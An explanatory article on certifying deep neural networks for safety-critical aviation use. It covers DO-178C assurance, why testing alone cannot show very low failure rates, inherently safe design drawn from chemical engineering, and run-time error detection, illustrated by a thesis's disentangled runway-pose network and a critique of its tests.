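# Certifying deep learning in safety-critical systems through inherently safe design and run-time error detection

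## Why a trained network does not fit software certification

Certification is the formal finding by an authority that a product meets its safety requirements. In civil aviation, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and their approval covers an aircraft's software as well as its wings and engines. Cars and medical devices have their own procedures. Certification depends on assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Engineers have spent decades agreeing on what evidence ordinary software needs.

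A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. For some tasks, especially reading camera images, it often does far better than hand-written software, and aircraft makers would like to use it to find runways and spot other traffic. But the usual certification evidence relies on people having written the program. Researchers have therefore proposed two substitutes: designing the network so that certain errors are impossible or unlikely, and monitoring it in operation to catch the errors that remain.

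### What certification asks of ordinary software

The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes the relevant European rules (paragraphs 1301 and 1309 of the certification specifications) as a single requirement that avionics should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions.

Manufacturers begin by listing the ways a function can fail and ranking each failure by its effect, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". Two industry documents, ARP4754 and ARP4761, describe this analysis. The ranking determines how much scrutiny the software gets. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that both the FAA and EASA accept, has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives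 for developers to meet and require more independent checks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 objectives for verification alone.

Much of this work is traceability. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and record the links in both directions. For example, one requirement might be that a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A reviewer can trace that requirement to a few lines of code, or trace any line back to the requirement it serves. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) explains that every line is there for a reason and every requirement is implemented in code.

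Developers also derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. Statement coverage means every statement ran. Decision coverage means every branching point came out both true and false. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The gear warning needs three tests for this: gear up at low altitude (the warning sounds), gear down at low altitude (silence), and gear up at high altitude (silence). Code that no requirement-based test reaches is a sign of a missing requirement, a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

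All of this assumes that a person wrote each line for a purpose and that another person can read the line and check.

### What training does to those demands

A network turns an image into an answer through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are typically random at first, so the answers are worthless. To train the network, the developers run it on a batch of images whose correct answers they know and compute a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong its answers were. They work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjust the weights accordingly. They repeat this many thousands of times, often for millions of weights. Then they freeze the weights, check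 the network on images not used in training, and install it.

Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that a frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine this answer when training and operation are both deterministic: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs on board, and the image. Only the image changes in flight. (Networks that keep learning in operation are harder to certify, and the work discussed here leaves them out.) But only two of the five are code, and a reviewer who reads both still knows almost nothing about what the network will do.

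Developers of a runway-finding network can write a high-level requirement, such as reporting the aircraft's distance from the centreline to within a set number of metres. They cannot write the lower-level requirements, which would be rules for finding the centreline from pixels, because they used a network precisely for lack of such rules. The images and their labels take the place of these rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the intended behaviour as emerging from training instead of from "shall" statements. The data therefore hold part of the requirement, which makes omissions hard to identify as errors. If the training set contains no wet runways, that counts as an error only if somebody wrote down beforehand, independently of the data, that it had to include them.

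Traceability is a bigger problem, because Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map particular weights to particular functions of the network. Weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of parameter data item, which is a file, such as a configuration table, that alters a program's behaviour without changing its code. But developers who use one must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. This is tedious for a table of fifty values, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network's weights.

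Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because a network satisfies it too easily. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so nearly every image exercises all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective with one image without learning how the network handles any other.

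The bodies that write aviation standards put the gap on record in 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns with the number AIR6988 that came out in Europe as EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), sets the existing system, software and hardware standards against the way developers build machine-learning systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns. Besides requirements and traceability, they include:

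- whether the training data are complete, correct and representative;
- how to find unintended behaviour that conventional verification would miss;
- whether designers and users can interpret what the system does;
- how to connect a component that engineers describe in probabilities to deterministic systems around it.

By their account, the statement concludes that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence on its own. Warwick reported the same conclusion for *Aviation Week* in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. ED-324, a standard meant to close the gap, is still in development, with a target of December 2026 according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

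The gap nearly disappears at the bottom of the scale. Level D requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every Level D objective if developers treat the trained model as a low-level requirement. This offers limited reassurance, because Level D omits the objectives that a network cannot meet. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small Level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who makes the decision. That agreement does not settle how to certify a network that steers the aircraft.

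### What testing alone can show

If nobody can inspect the network, running it for a long time and counting the failures might be enough, but how long depends on the target failure rate. For civil transport aircraft, the most commonly quoted target is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The target formally excludes software faults, an exemption they think is unreasonable. They don't think the target is too strict, because even at that rate, a single critical system, one of many on board, would have a probability of about 0.1 of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

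Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To lower that bound to 10⁻⁹, n has to be about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

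In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. They also examined whether repairing the program during testing helps. Reliability growth models use the record of earlier failures and repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment and found that exposing the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

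Machine-learning developers usually count images instead of hours, which makes the shortfall easier to see. If a network processes ten images a second and gets a million test images right, the same rule bounds its failure rate at three per million images. At 36,000 images an hour, that allows about one failure every nine hours. This calculation is crude because neighbouring video frames are not independent trials and downstream software can often smooth over one bad estimate. But the bound is eight orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁹ per hour, and it is not obvious that accounting for these effects would close the gap.

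Littlewood and Strigini also analyzed the problem in Bayesian terms, where an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer with no prior belief who has seen t₀ hours without failure should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the probability of another thousand is therefore one half. Anyone who wants to claim much more needs grounds for confidence beyond the test itself. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 10³ hours and wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours essentially has to believe in the 10⁶ figure before testing starts.

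For conventional software, that prior confidence comes largely from the traced requirements, reviewed code and measured coverage that DO-178C demands. Without those steps, the case for certifying a network is much weaker, because test hours alone could never have justified the claims made for conventional flight software either.

Conventional software has not been proven to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled paraphrasing DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, to mean that the required probability is very low, nobody can prove it in practice, and so certifiers adopt "some other, insufficient method". Two decades after that paraphrase, they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. Developers of a trained network lack even the indirect support that these practices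 provide.

By 2011, cheap computing had made it feasible to simulate very large amounts of testing, and the doubt became whether the simulator and the method of judging correct answers could be trusted. That doubt is serious for systems that use cameras. Forsberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained only on synthetic images did worse on real images than networks trained on real ones. A network can evidently pick up on differences between rendered and real scenes, so a clean record in simulation may be weak evidence of how it will perform in flight.

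### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Every bound above holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted on this for ordinary programs, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. The condition is much harder to meet for a network that processes camera images.

Engineers therefore begin by writing down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the network is meant to work. For a network that detects other aircraft, Gariel and colleagues include location, weather, time of day, level of traffic, and the attributes of the intruding aircraft and the camera. They want the applicant to list every external condition the system may encounter and the proportion in which each should occur. The final test images have to come from all parts of that domain. They should also come from different flights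 than the training images, and preferably from an independent party, so that the network can't score well merely because the test images resemble the training images.

An ODD describes conditions, but the network receives pixels. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image in which each pixel can be any of 2²⁴ colours. The number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list, and two landings under "dusk, light rain, asphalt" will never produce the same picture. Testers can only sample the images, so they get a statistical description of the network's behaviour.

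That description depends on the mix of images in the sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in the developers' data and the distribution in operation. Its effect can be calculated by dividing the ODD into conditions c. If p(c) is the share of images taken under condition c, and f(c) is the network's failure rate under it, the overall failure rate is the sum of p(c)·f(c) over all conditions. Suppose a network fails on 20% of images of wet runways at night, and such images make up 0.1% of the test set. They add 0.02 percentage points to the measured failure rate, which is easy to miss. At an airport where 10% of landings are on wet runways at night, they add 2 percentage points, a hundred times as much, even though the network is the same and every landing is inside the ODD.

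A shift can also come from something the ODD omits, such as a scratched lens or a new style of runway marking, or from an aircraft straying outside the ODD. A plain network lacks the explicit range checks that conventional programs often have, so it computes an answer for a photograph of a motorway just as it does for one of a runway. Forsberg and colleagues single out mistaking a motorway for a runway as an error that a vision-guided approach must avoid.

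### A network that locates an aircraft on a runway

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, pursues both of the proposed strategies and offers a small example. A single camera on the aircraft looks at the runway. From each image, the network must estimate the horizontal offset, which is how far the aircraft is to one side, and the yaw, which is the angle by which it is turned away from the runway's direction. A full description of position and orientation has six numbers, but Valentin keeps only these two for simplicity.

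The offset may be up to 10 metres and the yaw up to 15 degrees, in either direction. Within those limits the network has to work in any lighting, on any runway, and with objects nobody anticipated. Outside them it only has to reject the image, but this is difficult. If the aircraft is 12 metres to one side, a network trained only on offsets up to 10 metres may well output 9, which looks like a valid estimate. If an autopilot steers by that estimate, an undetected error of a few metres can put the aircraft off the runway, so the function would be unlikely to qualify for Level D.

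Valentin also assumes that each image has one right answer, which excludes images of two adjacent runways. Some airports have parallel runways, so a certifiable version would need a way to tell the network which runway is meant.

The resulting ODD defines only two quantities exactly. In steps of one metre and one degree, they give 21 offsets and 31 angles, and a test campaign can photograph all 651 combinations. Developers have no such grid for sunlight, tarmac, snow or objects beside the runway, but Valentin's specification requires a correct estimate or a rejection under those conditions too.

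## What counts as inherently safe design and what as run-time error detection

The runway network's specification requires either a correct estimate or a rejection. Inherently safe design aims to make the estimate correct, and run-time error detection aims to trigger a rejection when it is not. Both ideas come from older branches of engineering, where "inherently safe" had a fairly strict meaning before machine-learning researchers borrowed the term.

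### From chemical plants to machine learning

In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, blame a badly engineered bypass but say the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid or kept it below its boiling point. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, he proposed eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

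Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* lists several ways to make a plant inherently safer: use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or remove the dangerous equipment or operation. For example, a waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. This is safer because an operator can add too much sulphuric acid, whereas excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve.

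An article in NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, gives a more dramatic example from nitroglycerine production. Manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in stirred pots holding about a tonne, while operators watched the temperature from one-legged stools that kept them awake. The designers realised that the mixing was slow, not the reaction, and built a reactor that holds about a kilogram and produces nearly as much as the pots did. Most engineers would have kept the pots and added sensors and automatic valves. In the new reactor, the flow of acid draws in the glycerine, so if the acid stops, the glycerine stops too, without any controller.

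The same article ranks removing the hazard as the best safety measure. Next comes passive protection, such as fire insulation, which nobody has to switch on but which can fall off. Active protection, such as an automatic water spray, is third because it can fail to start, and procedures are the last resort. A monitor that checks a neural network's outputs is active protection, so it would rank third.

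In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) generalised Kletz's idea to all engineering, arguing that designers should exclude a hazard instead of merely enclosing it. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) applied all four to learned models.

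*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which can include not knowing those probabilities. Ordinary training deals only with risk, because it minimises the average loss over the training examples, and that average doesn't measure performance under conditions missing from the examples.

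For Varshney and Alemzadeh, inherently safe design means using models that people can read and excluding inputs that don't cause the outcome. Their example is a model they built to predict which IBM employees would resign. Because they insisted on readable if-then rules, they could see that some predictions depended on contracts obliging staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM acquired their company. The pattern was real but would not last, and developers who can see such a pattern can exclude it. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept explanations added afterwards to an opaque model as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

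Safety reserves are the equivalent of building a bridge for twice its maximum load. Let θ stand for something unknown about operation, such as the share of landings on wet runways at night. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of model h under that share, and R*(θ) the lowest loss any model could reach if its developers knew θ. Developers can then choose the h that minimises the largest gap over all plausible values of θ:

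max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

To achieve safe fail, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose the reject option, in which a model signals that it can't give a reliable answer. A person can then take over if there is time. In systems that act within milliseconds, they think only something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable manner, would work.

### Three parts, and the two that Valentin uses

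Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, reviewed about 300 papers and divided the techniques into three groups. The first, inherently safe design, covers transparent models, formal specification, and verification and testing. The second, enhancing performance and robustness, covers better architectures, training methods and data. The third, run-time error detection, covers uncertainty estimates, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and defences against deliberately manipulated ones. They treated the design of human-AI interaction separately, as a procedural safeguard.

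The three parts fit the older categories reasonably well. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), for example, had already proposed robustness techniques to improve safety margins.

| Engineering category | Traditional example | Counterpart in Varshney and Alemzadeh | Nearest part in Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Readable models, causal inputs | Inherently safe design |
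| Safety reserves | A bridge built for twice its maximum load | Training for the worst plausible conditions | Performance and robustness |
| Safe fail | A dead man's switch on a train | The reject option | Run-time error detection |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | User experience design, open data | Human-AI interaction, outside the three parts |

Valentin adopted this taxonomy in his master's thesis, which he wrote in 2022 and posted online in 2024. The runway example comes from this thesis, in which he concentrates on inherently safe design and run-time error detection. To narrow the gap between what machine-learning research offers and what safety-critical industries need, he states properties that a certifiable network should have, gives short programs that test for many of them, and proposes a network meant to have them all.

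Valentin probably sets performance and robustness aside because good scores can come from spurious correlations, patterns in the data that are unrelated to the task. Suppose a test team photographed every left-hand offset in the morning and every right-hand offset in the afternoon. A network could then score well by using the shadows. Valentin argues that a network for safety-critical use needs enough internal structure for engineers to check what it has learned, and that they must understand the cause of any failure before returning it to service. A higher test score provides neither that structure nor an explanation of a failure. Developers still need techniques that improve performance and robustness, however, because a network that has to reject half its images is of little use on a runway.

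### The two definitions

Mohseni and colleagues define inherently safe models as "intrinsically error-free or verifiable to be error-free" in their intended domain. No current neural network that processes camera images would meet this definition. A definition closer to Kletz's practice starts from one specific error rather than all possible errors.

Inherently safe design is the claim that a network's construction rules out a named error, or limits its size, for every input in a stated set. If f is the network, X the set of inputs, and E(x) the outputs that would count as the error for input x, the strict form of the claim is:

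f(x) is not in E(x), for every x in X

An inherently safe design has its protection in place before the first flight, so nothing has to detect a problem during operation. The evidence is an argument from how the system is built, such as a mathematical proof or an inspection of the structure. If the structure comes from training, developers also have to test whether training produced what they intended, and they can then usually claim only that the error the design guards against is unlikely.

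Run-time error detection is a claim about a network and a monitor together. The monitor must reject enough of the harmful outputs, early enough for a fallback to take over, without rejecting so many good outputs that the function becomes useless. It acts on each output before the autopilot uses it. The evidence is mostly statistical:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor accepts | error)

Suppose the runway network gets 1% of its images wrong, and the monitor rejects 95% of the wrong estimates and 2% of the correct ones. At ten images a second, the network makes 360 errors an hour, of which the monitor misses 18, and the monitor also rejects about 710 correct estimates. Mohseni and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which rejection makes a model more reliable but reduces the number of inputs it answers.

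The monitor's miss rate is hard to measure because testers can estimate it only from the network's errors, and a good network makes few. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failure rates, testers need about 300 errors, all caught by the monitor, to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in a hundred. If the network fails once per million images, collecting that many errors takes 300 million images, or nearly a year of continuous video. Testers can provoke errors deliberately, but those may not resemble the ones that occur in flight.

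### Techniques that are easy to confuse with them

Robust training makes errors rarer but doesn't rule out any particular error. A common method is to show the network two versions of an image, perhaps one slightly rotated, and penalise it for answering differently when the answer should be the same. This usually helps, but Mohseni and colleagues cite a finding that the best training methods for one kind of distribution shift can make a network perform worse under another.

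Fault tolerance keeps a system working when a component breaks, for example by having three computers vote on a result. It does little to protect against a network's own mistakes, because three working computers that run the same frozen network on the same misleading image will produce the same wrong offset.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, which are not the same as errors. The runway network might handle an unfamiliar style of runway marking well, and it might misjudge the offset in an ordinary picture. Anomaly detection can therefore be part of a monitor, provided someone has measured how well its alarms match actual errors.

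Operators may also track a network for months to see whether its inputs or accuracy are drifting, which can help them decide when to retrain it or restrict its use. This tracking doesn't count as run-time error detection here, because the trend appears too late to stop a bad estimate during a landing.

### Four borderline cases

Some networks have a bounded rate of change, so that for any two images x and x′, the outputs satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖, where L is a fixed number and ‖x − x′‖ measures how much the images differ. If L is 0.5 metres per unit, two images that are 0.2 units apart can't produce offsets more than 0.1 metres apart. Mohseni and colleagues place such limits under robust training. That fits when training merely discourages large values of L, but a limit enforced by the architecture excludes a named error, a large jump in the estimate after a tiny change in the image,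 and therefore counts as inherently safe design against that error. Neither version makes the estimate correct, since a network that reports zero offset for every image also satisfies the limit.

A built-in "reject" output counts as run-time error detection, even though developers include it from the start, because it protects the aircraft only if it responds to the right images. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, usually reject inputs that lie close to the boundary between two categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that in regions with no training data, the position of that boundary is largely guesswork, so an input can be far from it and still get an unreliable answer.

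The third case is a hard limit on the output. Developers can compute the offset as 10·tanh(z), where z is the network's last internal number and tanh is a function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. The network then cannot output an offset beyond 10 metres. This is inherently safe design against out-of-range outputs, but they are not the main hazard. When the aircraft is outside the 10-metre range, the limit even removes a warning sign that a monitor could have used. Limiting how sharply the autopilot can steer in response to the network's estimate would be closer to Kletz's intention, because it reduces the harm a wrong estimate can do.

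An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks that process the same image. Suppose five of them estimate offsets of 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 7.5 metres. Averaging the estimates, which gives 3.1 metres, is meant to reduce error, so it counts as improving performance. Using the spread between them to trigger an alarm is run-time error detection. Neither use is inherently safe design, because all five networks could make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same images.

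### Whether a perception network can be inherently safe

A strict reader of Kletz could object that no learned perception function is inherently safe. The hazard on the runway is that the autopilot acts on a wrong position, and this hazard remains as long as the autopilot relies on a network to estimate position from an image. Removing it would mean guiding the aircraft some other way. Much of the literature supports the objection. In 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* judged the field "far from reaching" inherently safe AI and left the category out. Mohseni and colleagues kept the category in their taxonomy but called provably error-free models an open problem.

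Kletz did not ask for the removal of every hazard. He wrote of "inherently safer" plants and warned that such designs do not guarantee complete safety. The improved nitroglycerine reactor limits the size of an explosion, but it still contains a kilogram of explosive, and its operator still needs a blast wall. By the same standard, a network can be inherently safer with respect to one error while remaining exposed to others.

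This reply is fair, but it works best for errors that are easy to define, such as jumps and out-of-range values. The error that matters most, an offset that is plausible but several metres wrong, is much harder to exclude because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image. Valentin makes the network represent offset and yaw separately from everything else in the scene, and he claims only that this makes common failures less likely. His design meets one of Varshney and Alemzadeh's conditions, since engineers inspect the same numbers that the network uses for its prediction. But training produces those numbers, so the case for relying on them rests partly on tests.

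A monitor is left to catch the remaining errors, and Hansson gives a reason to keep one even when the design looks excellent. He imagines a ship that analysts have calculated to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. He also wants each safety barrier to be independent of the one before it, so that it stays intact if the earlier one fails.

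## Networks built around the quantities they must predict

Valentin's design is a defence against shortcut learning, a network's reliance on spurious correlations that may be absent in operation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and suggests that it may be common to learning systems in general, including biological ones. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews cases such as classifiers that relied on the background and so changed their answer when the same object appeared in a different setting.

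Consider again the test team that photographed left-hand offsets in the morning and right-hand offsets in the afternoon. Let a be the offset worked out from the painted sidelines and b the offset guessed from the shadows. A network could output any blend of the two:

w·a + (1 − w)·b

In the team's images a and b agree, so every value of w gives the same loss and training does not favour w = 1. Once the schedule changes, the error is (1 − w)·(b − a). If w is 0.5 and the shadows indicate 8 metres when the aircraft is on the centreline, the estimate is 4 metres off. No number of additional images from the same campaign would reveal this problem.

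### Content, style and five assumptions

Valentin assumes that a few meaningful variables v produce each image x through an unknown process g*, so that x = g*(v), with some randomness for details such as the texture of the grass. He divides v into content, which the network must predict, and style, which is everything else. In the runway example, content is the offset and the yaw, while style includes the time of day, the choice of runway, and factors nobody has thought of.

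His method rests on five assumptions:

1. A small set of content and style variables describes each image.
2. Each content variable is a number within known limits, and the content variables are independent of one another. Knowing the yaw doesn't help anyone guess the offset.
3. Content is independent of style. Knowing the time of day doesn't help anyone guess the offset either.
4. The developers know how the content variables are distributed, and the training images cover their whole range. Valentin takes the distribution to be uniform.
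5. Each image has one right answer.

The morning-and-afternoon team violated the third assumption.

Under these assumptions, Valentin wants the network to form a disentangled representation, an internal encoding in which each number represents one independent, meaningful factor. One number should track only the offset and another only the yaw, while the rest can encode the style in any form. He also considered a fuller model that would capture intermediate causes, such as how the sun's angle produces shadows, but concluded that nobody can yet recover those from images in non-trivial cases.

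### Why unlabelled images are not enough

The cheapest way to get such an encoding would be to train on a large pile of unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. Take any set of two or more independent factors z. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although

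∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

Changing any one factor therefore changes every number in f(z), which is as entangled as an encoding can be.

For an example with two factors, suppose that the offset a and the yaw b, in suitable units, are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. Either pair can generate the same images with the same frequencies, so an algorithm that receives only images has no basis for choosing one pair over the other. The theorem also covers uniform distributions.

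Locatello and his co-authors also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for whatever structure real data may have, so some methods may happen to favour the right encoding. A developer seeking certification would need a reason to expect that the chosen method does so.

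Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, get round the theorem by training on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others. If two images have the same a but different b, only one number changes between them in the encoding (a, b), while both change in the mixed encoding. The pair therefore supplies the information that single images lack.

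They proved that with unlimited pairs, knowing how many factors differ is enough to recover the factors, even without knowing which ones differ. The proof requires independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible image-generating process, and enough variety in what the pairs share to single out each factor. The recovered values may be in a different order and on a different scale. They concede that real data may not meet these conditions. Thick fog, for example, violates invertibility because aircraft at two different offsets can produce the same grey image.

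On five data sets, including real images of a robot arm, models trained on image pairs with the practical version consistently beat unsupervised ones. The method worked best when few factors changed between the two images. Telling the algorithm which factor had changed usually helped, but it made results worse when other factors had changed as well.

### Encoder, decoder and head

Valentin specifies a variant of this method built on a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each. A decoder then redraws the image from values sampled around those means. The loss penalises differences between the redrawn image and the original, and it also penalises encodings that stray from a standard normal distribution.

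The two images in each training pair share one content variable and differ otherwise. Suppose both show an aircraft 3 metres to the right, and the encoder's offset numbers for them are 0.4 and 0.6. Before decoding, the training program replaces both numbers with their average, 0.5. If the encoder had used that number to record the sunlight, averaging would mix the two images' sunlight values, and the decoder would redraw both images less accurately. Over many pairs, this trains the encoder to use the number for the offset, which the two images share.

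The last part is the head, which turns the content numbers into metres and degrees. It has no trained weights. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let the permitted range run from l to h. The estimate is:

y = l + (h − l)·Φ(z)

For z = 1, Φ(z) is 0.841, and the offset is −10 + 20 × 0.841, or 6.8 metres. One more annotated pair per variable determines which direction is positive. Valentin also trains several encoders, so that disagreement among them can serve as a warning.

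The head depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If the aircraft in the training images actually stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, the encoder would spread those offsets over the whole normal distribution, and the head would double every estimate.

The design still requires someone to measure the aircraft's position, although Valentin presents it as needing no numerical labels. The loss function uses none, but in his procedure the developers first collect images with annotated content and then pair those whose values match.

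The runway model exists only as a specification. Valentin acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence yet that it works, either from its prediction errors or from the tests he devised for it. He does cite experiments by others in which the underlying method worked on images from a real camera.

### Two tests of the encoding

Valentin's tests use ordinary linear regression on images for which the true factors are known. The one-to-one test takes one content variable at a time, say the offset, and fits it as a weighted sum of all the encoded numbers. For each weight it computes

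T = estimated weight / standard error of that weight

and asks whether a value so far from zero would be surprising if the true weight were zero. At the usual 5% level, that means T above about 2 or below about −2. The encoding passes if exactly one number has a significant weight for the offset and a different one for the yaw.

The separation test checks whether the content numbers can predict each labelled style variable, such as the time of day. The encoding passes if no weight is significant.

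The tests don't quite match the model, because they fit straight lines and Φ is a curve. This has little effect, since the correlation between a standard normal variable and its Φ value is about 0.98.

### Whether the argument holds

Valentin's case for the design can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- The content numbers recover the pose.
- They carry no information about style.
- The head receives nothing except the content numbers.
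- Therefore the network is very unlikely to rely on spurious correlations.

The inference is sound if the premises hold for every image the aircraft will encounter. An engineer can confirm the premise about the head by reading the program, which isn't possible with an ordinary network. The other two premises depend on what the network learned in training. The averaging doesn't guarantee them, because it happens only during training, and in flight the network has only a single image.

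Developers can check pose recovery by comparing estimates with measured positions across the whole range. Checking for the absence of style is much harder, and the separation test has several gaps.

The test can miss a leak that isn't linear. Suppose the encoding shifts the estimate a metre to the right in the early morning and late evening and a metre to the left around noon. Over a full day the rises and falls cancel, so a straight line fitted to time of day has a slope of zero, and the test passes an encoding that is wrong by a metre. Training a more flexible model to predict style from the content numbers would catch this leak. Another of Valentin's checks might also catch it. Engineers vary one content number and look at the images the decoder produces, in which the runway should move sideways while the sky stays the same. But these images come from the decoder rather than the camera,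 and the decoder was trained together with the encoder, so the two could share an error.

An encoding may also pass only because there was too little data to detect a leak. With n images, the smallest correlation that reaches significance is roughly 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 images and 0.02 for 10,000. An encoding whose offset number has a correlation of 0.1 with the time of day will usually pass with 100 images and almost always fail with 10,000, so a developer is more likely to pass by collecting less data. A perfect encoding can still fail by chance. Two content numbers and ten style variables make 20 comparisons, and at the 5% level the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the comparisons are independent. It would be better to require developers to show, with a given confidence, that the leak is below a limit stated in metres of offset.

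The separation test also can't be run on style variables without labels, such as a scratched lens or a new kind of runway marking that nobody anticipated. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that the usual measures of disentanglement need annotations of the true factors, and Valentin's tests need them too.

Crosswind may violate the assumption that the content variables are independent. Wind from the left pushes an aircraft to the right, and the pilot may turn the nose left to compensate, so offset and yaw are likely to be correlated in real landings. The loss, however, pulls the content numbers towards independence, which can favour a mixture of offset and yaw over their true values. Developers could avoid this by photographing every combination of offset and yaw on a grid. Valentin also allows for groups of content variables that depend on each other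 but not on the rest. Within such a group, though, the network could infer part of the yaw from the offset, a shortcut that fails in an unusual gust.

If the images follow the morning-and-afternoon schedule, even a perfect encoder fails the separation test, because the offset itself predicts the time of day. The test is informative only on images in which style varies independently of content, and the training pairs need the same variety. But an ordinary network trained on such images would also gain little from using the shadows. Most of the protection may therefore come from the careful data collection. No model has been trained, so there is no comparison to show how much the architecture adds.

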